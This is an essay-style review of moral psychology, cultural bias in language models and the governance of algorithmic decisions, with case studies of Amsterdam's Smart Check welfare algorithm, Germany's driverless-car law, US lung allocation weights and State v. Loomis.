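A judgement may have a purpose other than giving the right verdict. Barrett and Saxe describe village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, which settle disputes between neighbours or spouses. For accidents and first offences, these courts ignore intentions because their aim is to restore peace, which survey participants have no need to do when they read about a stranger's offence. Relatives usually help to pay the compensation, but repeat offenders lose that help. Serious cases go to formal courts, which require evidence of intent.

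In *Persons Without Qualities* (2019), Jarrett Zigon rejects basing the ethics of data-driven technology on principles or rules, and argues that such a machine could be called ethical only if it were capable of "empathic attunement" to people. This requirement is too strict for some machines. A kidney-matching program can treat patients fairly without being attuned to any of them, and we judge tax officials more by their fairness than their empathy. Zigon's objection is stronger for a chatbot that someone consults every day, since its advice may shape their habits as well as settle individual questions.

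### Does culture have to go into an equation?

Awad and colleagues count cultural findings only once they are part of a mathematical model, and there is a reasonable case for this condition. A program runs on numbers, so a finding that never changes a rule, a weight or an input will not change what the program does. A researcher who writes an equation also commits to predictions that can fail. In the exchange with Sperber, Barrett makes the related point that an ethnographer's explanation can survive for decades because so few people know the place well enough to challenge it.

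Nor is self-formation impossible to formalise. Suppose that each time a woman acts shyly, her actual shyness moves a tenth of the way from its present level to the level she is acting out:

new shyness = old shyness + 0.1 × (acted shyness − old shyness)

If she starts at 0.2 and always acts at 1, she reaches 0.72 after ten occasions. The equation captures the idea that acts create feelings, but it would also describe someone who gradually gets used to cheating. A modeller has to listen to the woman to learn that she regards the change as an improvement, and why.

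Researchers need fieldwork of this kind before they write the equation, to decide what the variables should be, and afterwards, to check whether the numbers still mean what they are supposed to mean. For instance, Curtin and colleagues (2020) coded societies by whether they punish killers regardless of intent, and classed the Igbo of Nigeria as an intermediate case. Barrett and Saxe object that, according to a specialist on Igbo justice, the Igbo distinguish murder from manslaughter and negotiate the penalty according to the circumstances. If the condition were taken literally, that correction would be irrelevant until someone had modelled it.

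Adding variables to a model soon leaves too little data to estimate each weight. A model that weights intention separately for each of ten societies and four kinds of act has 40 weights. If the weight also depends on whether the judge wants to punish or to reconcile, and on whether the offender is a relative, a neighbour or a stranger, there are 240. The 322 participants in Barrett and colleagues' study judged four stories each, which gives about five judgements per weight. Larger studies could help, but only with distinctions that researchers had already noticed.

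### Whose views do language models reproduce?

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from a few societies. *Which Humans?* (Mohammad Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared an early ChatGPT model's answers with those of people around the world. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Yan Tao and colleagues, 2024) found that five OpenAI models gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the later models to answer as a person from a particular country would, the match improved for 71–81% of countries.

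Two studies from 2025 looked specifically at moral questions. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models Moral Machine dilemmas in more than 100 languages, and found that the models matched human preferences considerably better in some languages than in others. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Simon Münker compared models' answers to a moral questionnaire with those of people in 19 cultural settings. The models understated the differences between cultures, and larger models were not consistently better.

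Newer models may do better, and questionnaire answers may not predict the advice a model gives in a long conversation. Telling a model to answer as a Fijian would is a crude remedy, because it assumes that a country has one morality. The written record is also uneven. The 603 sources that Curry and colleagues used had a median publication date of 1967, and professional ethnographers wrote many of them. A language model may therefore have learned about a small society's ethics largely from visitors who described it two generations ago.

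### What moral diversity does not settle

This variation does not show that every morality is equally valid. People who share the same values can disagree about a case because they hold different factual beliefs. Someone who believes that incest will ruin the whole village's harvest doesn't need unusual values to condemn a couple who did not know they were related. Even where values do differ, one side may be wrong, because the difference is a fact about what people think.

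Evidence of agreement doesn't refute relativism either. In Barrett and colleagues' second set of stories, one man hit a weak person because he believed this was a praiseworthy way to toughen the victim up. No society excused him for his beliefs, and the researchers suggest that some form of belief in objective morality may be close to universal. But in the story, the man's own community disagreed with him, so someone who thinks morality is relative to a community would condemn him too.

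Designers cannot simply adopt the values that everyone shares. The cooperative values that Curry and colleagues found included revenge, and few people would want a machine to encourage it, no matter how many societies approve of it. Variation between societies does not give designers a reason to follow local opinion either. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association's executive board warned that one society may regard as antisocial what another considers a human right. In 1999 the association adopted a declaration in support of human rights, although anthropologists had not found in the meantime that societies agreed on them.

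Suppose a mediation service in Fiji wants software to recommend compensation when someone has caused harm by an honest mistake. Its designers could have the software excuse the mistake, as people in Los Angeles tend to, or recommend full compensation. Even if they follow local opinion, they still have to choose whose opinion to follow. In a study that Barrett and Saxe describe, Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent did.

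## How do institutions and social life limit what a model can say?

Even the studies that compared societies mostly asked people for verdicts on acts. The sociologist Abend (2014) argues in *What the Science of Morality Doesn't Say about Morality* that such verdicts are a small and peculiar sample of moral life in any society. In most experiments, Abend says, one person judges an act in an imaginary situation at one moment, and the judgement is clear, final and expressed in words such as "permissible" or "wrong". The kidney and trolley surveys fit this description closely.

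Besides reaching moral verdicts, people ask themselves moral questions that they never answer, such as why they live the way they do. They urge friends not to lie to a spouse, admire heroes, try to become more honest and tell stories about where their community came from. Abend argues that findings about verdicts don't support conclusions about these other activities unless someone shows that they all work the same way.

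### Thick concepts and institutions

"Permissible" and "wrong" are thin concepts, which evaluate an act without describing it, unlike thick concepts such as dignity and exploitation. In *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology*, FitzGerald and Goldie looked at a highly evaluative BBC article about British politicians who had fiddled their expenses. Its writer used evaluative words such as "idle", "stubborn" and "prurient", but only one of the eight thin concepts that FitzGerald and Goldie list, "imprudent".

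Many thick concepts make sense only where certain institutions exist. Giving money to a waiter is tipping, but giving it to the judge hearing your case is bribery, because a judge has a duty to be impartial. Similarly, fiddling parliamentary expenses was impossible before parliaments paid expenses. People also apply thick concepts differently over time, so an unpaid internship may look like a favour to one generation and exploitation to the next. Abend also argues that thick concepts are a problem for the idea of a universal moral faculty, because a capacity built into every human brain could not by itself contain a concept that depends on courts or wages.

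A model that reduces a case to a score loses information about what is wrong and how to fix it. Suppose it rates a cleaning job at 0.2 out of 1 for acceptability. The job could get that score because it is exploitative, degrading or dangerous. If it is exploitative, the employer should raise the pay. If it is degrading, the managers should treat the cleaners differently, and if it is dangerous, the cleaners need better equipment.

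Moral psychologists can fairly reply to part of this criticism that experiments have to simplify, and that vision scientists learned a lot by showing people plain lines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a move towards hybrid theories, in which culture greatly modifies a shared biological core. On such a theory, local concepts like bribery could build on more general reactions to cheating, and asking people for simple verdicts might be a reasonable way to study those reactions. Abend's claims about what people's moral lives consist of are also conjectures, as Abend acknowledges.

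Whether reactions to bribery build on something simpler is an empirical question, and experiments that never mention bribery can't answer it. Historians and sociologists would also have to explain how judges came to have the duties that make a payment a bribe.

### Five errors of abstraction

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make a related complaint in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* about engineers who try to make machine learning fair. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This makes software manageable, but Selbst and colleagues identify five "traps", or errors that it causes when the software is supposed to be fair.

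The framing trap is the mistake of modeling only part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose a program recommends jail before trial for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges always follow it for the first group but release half of the flagged defendants in the second, the court jails 20 of every 100 defendants in the first group and only 10 of every 100 in the second, even though the program recommended jail at the same rate for both.

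The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a solution in a setting it doesn't fit. When an employer screens CVs, the worse mistake is usually to reject a good candidate, since an interview can still catch a bad one. When a court screens defendants, many people worry most about jailing someone who posed no danger. Code that equalises the rate of missed good candidates across groups would, if reused in a court, equalise the rate of missed offenders and do nothing about people jailed needlessly.

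The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the whole of a social concept. US regulators become suspicious of a hiring test if one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's, and some researchers have turned this threshold into a measure of bias. If the pass rates are 50% and 35%, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. But in law this is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

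The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the organisation that adopts it. Awad and colleagues suggest, for example, that a judge may be tempted to rely on a bail program in a way that shifts blame to it if a decision becomes controversial.

The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer to a problem involves technology. A court worried about missed hearings could send defendants reminders or pay their bus fares without scoring anyone's risk.

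Researchers can correct some of these errors through better modelling, for example by studying how judges respond to scores and retesting a program in each new court. Selbst and colleagues also say that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, not of the tools within them. They are right that a court can be unfair even when its program looks fair, but their claim seems slightly too strong, because a program that deducted points for a person's race would itself be unfair in any court.

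### When people adapt to the model

A model can also become wrong because people react to it. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that human drivers will learn to exploit cautious self-driving cars by changing lanes late or refusing to give way. In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to make a similar prediction about pedestrians, who have less reason to wait if cars always stop. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, made its cars more assertive in 2025 because their caution had been disrupting traffic. The change doesn't show that other drivers had learned to take advantage of that caution.

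An invented example shows how the feedback would work. Suppose human drivers cut in during 5% of encounters when everyone around them is human. Engineers build a car that leaves larger gaps the more often it expects someone to cut in, and larger gaps tempt more drivers to do so:

next year's rate = 5% + 0.5 × the rate the car expects

In the first year, the car predicts that 5% of people will cut in, and the actual rate becomes 7.5%. The engineers retrain it to predict 7.5%, and the rate rises to 8.75%. If they keep retraining, the rate settles at 10% and the car's predictions become perfectly accurate, but half of the behaviour it predicts is a reaction to the car. If each extra percentage point in the prediction raised the actual rate by 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the rate would keep rising until everybody cut in. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who call this performative prediction, proved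 in 2020 that under certain conditions repeated retraining settles if people react weakly enough.

Using a model of moral judgement could change the behaviour and opinions it describes. In the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues, respondents favoured patients who had drunk little before their diagnosis. If a hospital used that preference to break ties, patients would have a reason to understate their drinking, and a rule meant to reward healthy habits would partly reward lying. People who had lived with the rule for ten years might also come to think it normal. A new survey would then find more support for the rule, partly because it had been in use.

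### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to avoid such problems. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a program to flag welfare applications for investigation. The same year, a scandal emerged over a national algorithm for detecting fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

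MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later investigated Smart Check together, with the city's cooperation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results.

Until then, a caseworker had read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, but they could still delay money that people badly needed. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

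The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided features that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose a type of algorithm that lets staff see what raised a person's score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether it needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

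Smart Check modelled people's judgements. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations that city employees had labelled as worthwhile or not, and the city admitted that these labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### The bias tests

The city first tested the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the result depended on the measure:

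| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row shows a bias against foreigners and the third a bias against Dutch citizens. As with COMPAS, no choice of measure could make both gaps disappear. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

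To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. This almost removed the gap between the two groups, but the gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

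### The objections and the pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and dropped some features, including age, in response to its comments. After two more meetings the council stopped taking part, and in March 2022 it told the city to end the experiment. It argued that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said that the council had distrusted the project from the start.

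Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also questioned whether a city may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023, running nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July. The model flagged more people than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. Its biases also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also at greater risk, which the city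 had not checked.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later explained that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city dropped the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

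### What better modelling could have fixed

The excess of flags was probably the easiest problem to solve. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation and that a score of 0.56, the threshold for a flag, meant a 56% chance of deserving it. If only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, but they otherwise resemble the training cases, an application with that score has only about a 9% chance of deserving it. Lighthouse Reports says that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

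They found the reversed bias harder to explain. More data would at least have shown how much of it was real. Suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications, 80 of them wrongly, and that 44 of those 80 came from women and 36 from men. If equal numbers of men and women applied, women were wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. A pilot ten times as long could have shown whether the gap was bias or chance, so on this point de Koning's request for more time was reasonable.

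The Participation Council's main objection did not depend on any of these results, since the council told the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. A more accurate and less biased model would still have scored everyone who asked for help to find the 3% who were cheating. Someone who thinks that is disproportionate would still object if the errors fell evenly on men and women.

After dropping Smart Check, the city went back to having caseworkers judge applicants, although it had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was a decision too. When reporters asked van der Vliet about the caseworkers' bias, she replied that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory. Her position is consistent, but her objection is to how the city investigates people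 on welfare, with or without an algorithm. Until 2007, the city used no algorithm and visited every applicant at home, which was arguably more intrusive.

The failure of Smart Check suggests that a city can follow nearly all the standard advice on responsible AI without settling whether it should build the system. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. The failure is only weak evidence that a fair welfare algorithm is impossible.

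### Measuring effects and choosing which ones count

Computational social science, which uses large data sets and simulations to study how people behave, can answer many of the factual questions. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data and received only the totals from them. The tests compared applicants by gender, age, nationality and parenthood, before and after the reweighting. A simulation could also estimate how many investigations a higher threshold would prevent, or how applicants would change their behaviour once they knew which features raised their score.

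Someone still has to decide what to measure. The city defined a wrongful flag as a harm and tried to distribute it evenly. It did not count the worry of applicants it investigated for good reason, many of whom may have made an honest mistake on a form. It also did not compare parents with other applicants, because nobody had put parents on the list of groups to protect.

The people affected may also judge success differently from everyone else. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 987 Americans whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide on benefits, if the program were faster but wrongly rejected more people. On average, respondents accepted a 2.4 percentage point increase in wrongful rejections for each week saved. But on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to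 100 (definitely the program), people who claimed welfare scored 5.9 points lower than people who didn't.

That gap is modest, but averaging the two groups together almost hides it. Claimants made up about a fifth of the sample, so the overall average is only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that set its program by the overall average would mostly be following people who will never use it.

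Asking non-claimants to imagine being on welfare doesn't fully solve the problem. They overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 6.4 points in the American study, and by 4.2 points in a British one that paid them for accurate guesses. The British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Telling respondents that they could appeal to a human didn't significantly change their preferences. These surveys give a government good reason to consult claimants separately, but they don't show how much more a claimant's view should count than a taxpayer's.

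Dong and colleagues also warn that people who need benefits may not apply if they fear a false accusation of fraud. Researchers could estimate how many people a program like Smart Check would deter. But an eligible person too frightened to apply costs the city nothing, so the city would count that person as a success if it judged the program by money saved. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not claimed it. That program would increase spending every time it worked, so it would fail by the standard of saving €2.4 million a year.

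## Who has the authority to decide, and who answers for the decision?

Amsterdam's data scientists probably understood Smart Check better than anyone else in the city, but they had no authority to end the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, had that authority. He ended the pilot and later had to justify his decision.

Three questions about a decision are separate: whether it is correct, whether the person who made it was entitled to make it, and who has to answer for it. If a football referee awards a goal although the ball never crossed the line, the decision is wrong but the goal counts, because the rules let the referee award it. A spectator who saw that the ball stayed out cannot change the score. If the referee took a bribe, the league can ban them even if the ball did cross the line. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a similar comparison in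 *The Concept of Law* (1961) to show that a court's ruling can be final without being infallible.

A perfectly accurate model of moral judgement could only be used to determine whether a decision is correct. If a surgeon followed it and gave a kidney to the fifth person on the official waiting list, the choice might be right, but the first four people could still ask what entitled the surgeon to make it and who will answer to them for it.

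### Does being right give someone authority?

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that being right doesn't give someone the authority to decide for others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines replying to an expert who wants to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argues that authority over other people needs a justification they can accept from any reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. They would also disagree about whether a model is a moral expert, since any test of its moral accuracy depends on a value premise.

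Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* is more favourable to accurate models. For Raz, an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A patient who wants to recover has good reason to follow software that calculates drug doses better than any doctor. Perhaps a good enough moral model could have authority in the same way.

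But Raz makes exceptions for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and giving away one's kidney is plausibly one of them. Raz also thinks an authority must be able to settle what people do. If two hospitals followed two equally accurate models that broke ties differently, they could promise the same kidney to different patients. Somebody would have to choose one model for both hospitals, and neither model's accuracy would determine who that should be.

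### What law adds

Legal systems deal with this by giving particular people the power to decide, subject to conditions such as impartiality. Awad and colleagues note that most plans for rationing intensive care leave the choice to "triage officers", clinicians who are not treating any of the patients. A patient's own doctor might judge just as accurately, but the other patients would have less reason to accept the result.

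Another condition is that officials give reasons. If a welfare office refuses an application and explains that the applicant's income is too high, the applicant may notice that the office counted a loan from a relative as income. They can then appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. If the office gave only a score of 0.61, the applicant would have no stated reason to dispute.

Appeals are one of the main ways to discover a model's mistakes, so without them it would be hard to know whether a model was perfect. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that hearings also respect people's dignity, because they treat a person as someone with their own view of the case. By this argument, a hearing would have some value even if the model were perfect and the result could not change.

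Officials also settle what the law's words mean. Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this open texture, and thought that no drafting could remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every case. Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that even the clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. If veterans want to mount a working army truck in the park as a memorial, the truck is a vehicle, but keeping it out may not serve the purpose of the ban.

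A court's ruling that an electric scooter is a vehicle binds the rider and may bind later courts. A language model could give the same answer with better arguments, but the rider would still be free to ignore it.

Suppose a model could predict every court's rulings. This would be very useful to a lawyer, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that the law is nothing more than a prediction of what courts will do. But a judge deciding a case has to ask what the ruling should be, and can't answer that by predicting their own ruling. If all judges followed the model, its predictions would come true because judges obeyed them.

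### Can a program apply the law?

Some lawyers and computer scientists think that much of the law is computable. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues wrote a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. Under the Act, for example, a person born in the UK is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there when they were born. Once someone enters the facts, a computer can work out whether the person is a citizen. In 2021, the designers of Catala, a programming language for legal texts, translated the French rules on family benefits into code and found an error in the government's own software. Defenders can add that a program treats identical cases identically, which tired officials do not always do.

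Critics reply that the programmer has to interpret the law before writing any code. Lisa Shay and colleagues (2013) tested this with speed limits, which look as easy to compute as any law. They asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue tickets for a recorded car journey, and the number of tickets varied widely between programs. For example, if a device records a car's speed every second, ten minutes above the limit produces 600 readings, which could count as one offence or 600 under the same speed limit.

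Other rules refer directly to an official's judgement. Under the Nationality Act, the home secretary must be satisfied that a foreigner applying for citizenship is of "good character". The 1986 approach can only rely on the user to enter whether this condition holds. A modern language model could use an applicant's history to generate arguments for either side, which weakens the old objection that computers can't handle such terms. But the Act makes citizenship depend on the home secretary's decision, which a persuasive argument from somebody else can't replace.

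A parliament can give a program's output legal force. Germany, for instance, has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 2017. A legal decision can therefore come from a computer, but critics are right that the computer's authority has to come from people who already have it, and that somebody must still decide what the rules mean when a taxpayer objects.

### Germany's law on driverless cars

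Germany leaves some decisions about driverless cars to software and others to people. Its Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect on 28 July 2021 according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), allows cars without a driver on public roads, but only in areas that the authorities have approved. The federal government explained in its bill for this law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), that a car which cannot follow the traffic rules in some places may not operate there. Level crossings without barriers might be an example.

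The law also requires a human "technical supervisor", who can switch the car off from outside and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid white line. Human drivers would go round it, but a car that may never cross the line would be stuck. Under the German rules, the car stops safely and suggests a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out.

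For collisions, the law requires an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If some harm is unavoidable, it takes into account the importance of what is at risk, with human life first.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it gives no weight to personal characteristics such as age or sex.

If a car cannot avoid hitting either a parked van or a cyclist, it must hit the van. If it must hit one of two cyclists, the choice may not be based on age. A 2022 ordinance added that a car must not prioritize its passengers over people outside it. A Mercedes representative had earlier said that the company's cars would protect their occupants first.

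The German law does not specify what a car should do if it will kill five people unless it swerves and kills one. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour swerving. But most German legal scholars believe, as the 2017 Ethics Commission also held, that the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids the state to offset lives against each other. The federal government argued in its bill that lawmakers could not settle every dilemma in advance, and that general rules would give programmers a better framework.

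This leaves manufacturers much freedom. Their cars need approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, but it has no explicit rule about numbers to apply. An engineer also cannot work out from "reduce harm" how to compare a 30% chance of killing one person with a 10% chance of killing four. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.3 against 0.4), but someone might think it worse to put one person in so much danger.

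The law matches the Ethics Commission's position on age rather than the preferences of the Moral Machine's visitors. It leaves open whether to give priority to saving more lives, which most people support. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair again defend giving weight to such preferences in a 2025 book. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) largely accepts their approach but criticises them for neglecting engineering. Hölzer argues that cars in danger of crashing should brake by default instead of swerving, partly because philosophers still can't explain when redirecting harm is permissible.

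There is a good argument for a rule that saves the greater number. If six people don't know which five of them will be in a car's path and which one will be on the side road, each has a 5/6 chance of dying if the car goes straight on and a 1/6 chance if it swerves. All six would have reason to agree in advance that the car should swerve. But people don't all face the same risk, and someone who usually walks alone is more likely to be the person on the side road than someone who usually walks in a group of five, and might reasonably refuse.

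Parliament could have weighed these arguments and decided the matter itself. It was entitled to leave the matter open, but that left private companies to decide a public question. Few people have felt the effects so far. As of 27 April 2026, no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for this level of automation, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service.

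### How the United States set the weights for donated lungs

The US system for allocating donated lungs shows how an official procedure can use calculation to choose between values. Federal rules require the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network to consider medical urgency, make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants, place organs efficiently, and give patients access to transplants, including children, who have special needs. The network may rank patients by where they live only as far as these aims require.

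*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the network's lung committee turned these aims into a score out of 100. The table shows the original weights and those in force since May 2026.

| What earns points | Original weight | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Being likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
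| A blood type, antibodies or height that makes a match hard to find | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

Every candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each line, and the program multiplies each rating by that line's weight. The original weight for urgency was 0.25, so a patient rated 75.608 for urgency received 18.902 points.

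The committee first analysed the old rules, which sorted candidates into groups by distance before ranking them by how ill they were. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above a healthier one at 249. Researchers estimated that distance effectively had a weight of 81% and medical priority 10%.

Next, 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared the aims in pairs. Researchers then simulated ten sets of weights. The simulation predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old rules and 260 under the weights the committee chose. Giving urgency twice as much weight as survival after a transplant would have lowered the number to 231, but slightly more recipients would have died within two years of a transplant (23.7% against 23.4%).

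The committee accepted 29 more predicted deaths on the waiting list to give survival after transplant the same weight as survival on the list. Survey participants had also favoured equal weights, but they gave about 40% of the total weight to patients who are hard to match, while the committee gave 15%.

It made another value judgement in how it scored urgency. The points rise faster as a patient's time runs out, because one day is a quarter of the time left to someone with four days, but only a hundredth for someone with 100. For survival after a transplant, every extra day adds the same number of points. Miller and Alcorn explain that the urgency scale is about fairness and the survival scale is about total benefit.

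The public could comment on the plan for two months in 2021 before it went to the network's board, and the new system began in 2023. If a score doesn't reflect a patient's situation, a review board can grant an exception. The weights drew their authority from a body that federal law had authorised, which published its reasons and could change its mind. Because that authority didn't come from the survey, it is a less serious problem that the 196 volunteers were not a representative sample.

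In November 2025 the board raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and reduced all the others in proportion. Hospitals had been receiving more organs out of the official order since the new system began, according to the *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The board made the change by a more controversial route, an emergency procedure that allowed it to vote before asking for public comments. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, reports that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change because more of the sickest patients might die waiting.

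The earlier simulations offer limited support for this fear. Raising the weight on distance to 15% increased predicted deaths from 260 to 269, but that version took the points only from urgency and survival. Opponents also object to the procedure. Some commenters on HRSA's page point out that the change took effect nearly six months after the vote, a long time for an emergency. The two complaints are independent, since patients could still say that the board should have consulted them first even if the new weights saved lives, and consulting everyone would not have guaranteed the right weights.

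### Rights against automated decisions

People who had no say in designing a system may still have rights against its decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

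EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities say an organisation cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final decision.

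The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for companies and public bodies. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices, including predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. It also sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess claims for welfare or help judges to apply the law. Makers of these systems must design them so that a human can oversee and override them. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that harms them. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

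US courts have been more permissive. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge mentioned a high COMPAS risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so nobody could check how it had produced the score.

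In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It pointed out that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had given other reasons. The court ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings to judges that, among other things, the formula is secret and the scores describe groups, not individuals.

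The ruling in State v. Loomis leaves the authority to sentence with the judge, but it is less convincing on how the judge can give reasons for the sentence. A judge who doesn't know how COMPAS weighs a defendant's record cannot explain that part of the assessment. A warning that the score may be unreliable doesn't show how much to discount it. Publishing the formula would fix some of these problems, but it would not settle whether a court may lengthen a person's sentence because of what similar people did.

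### Who answers when something goes wrong?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and its user may understand it even less. When it harms someone, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

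In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish compares the people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

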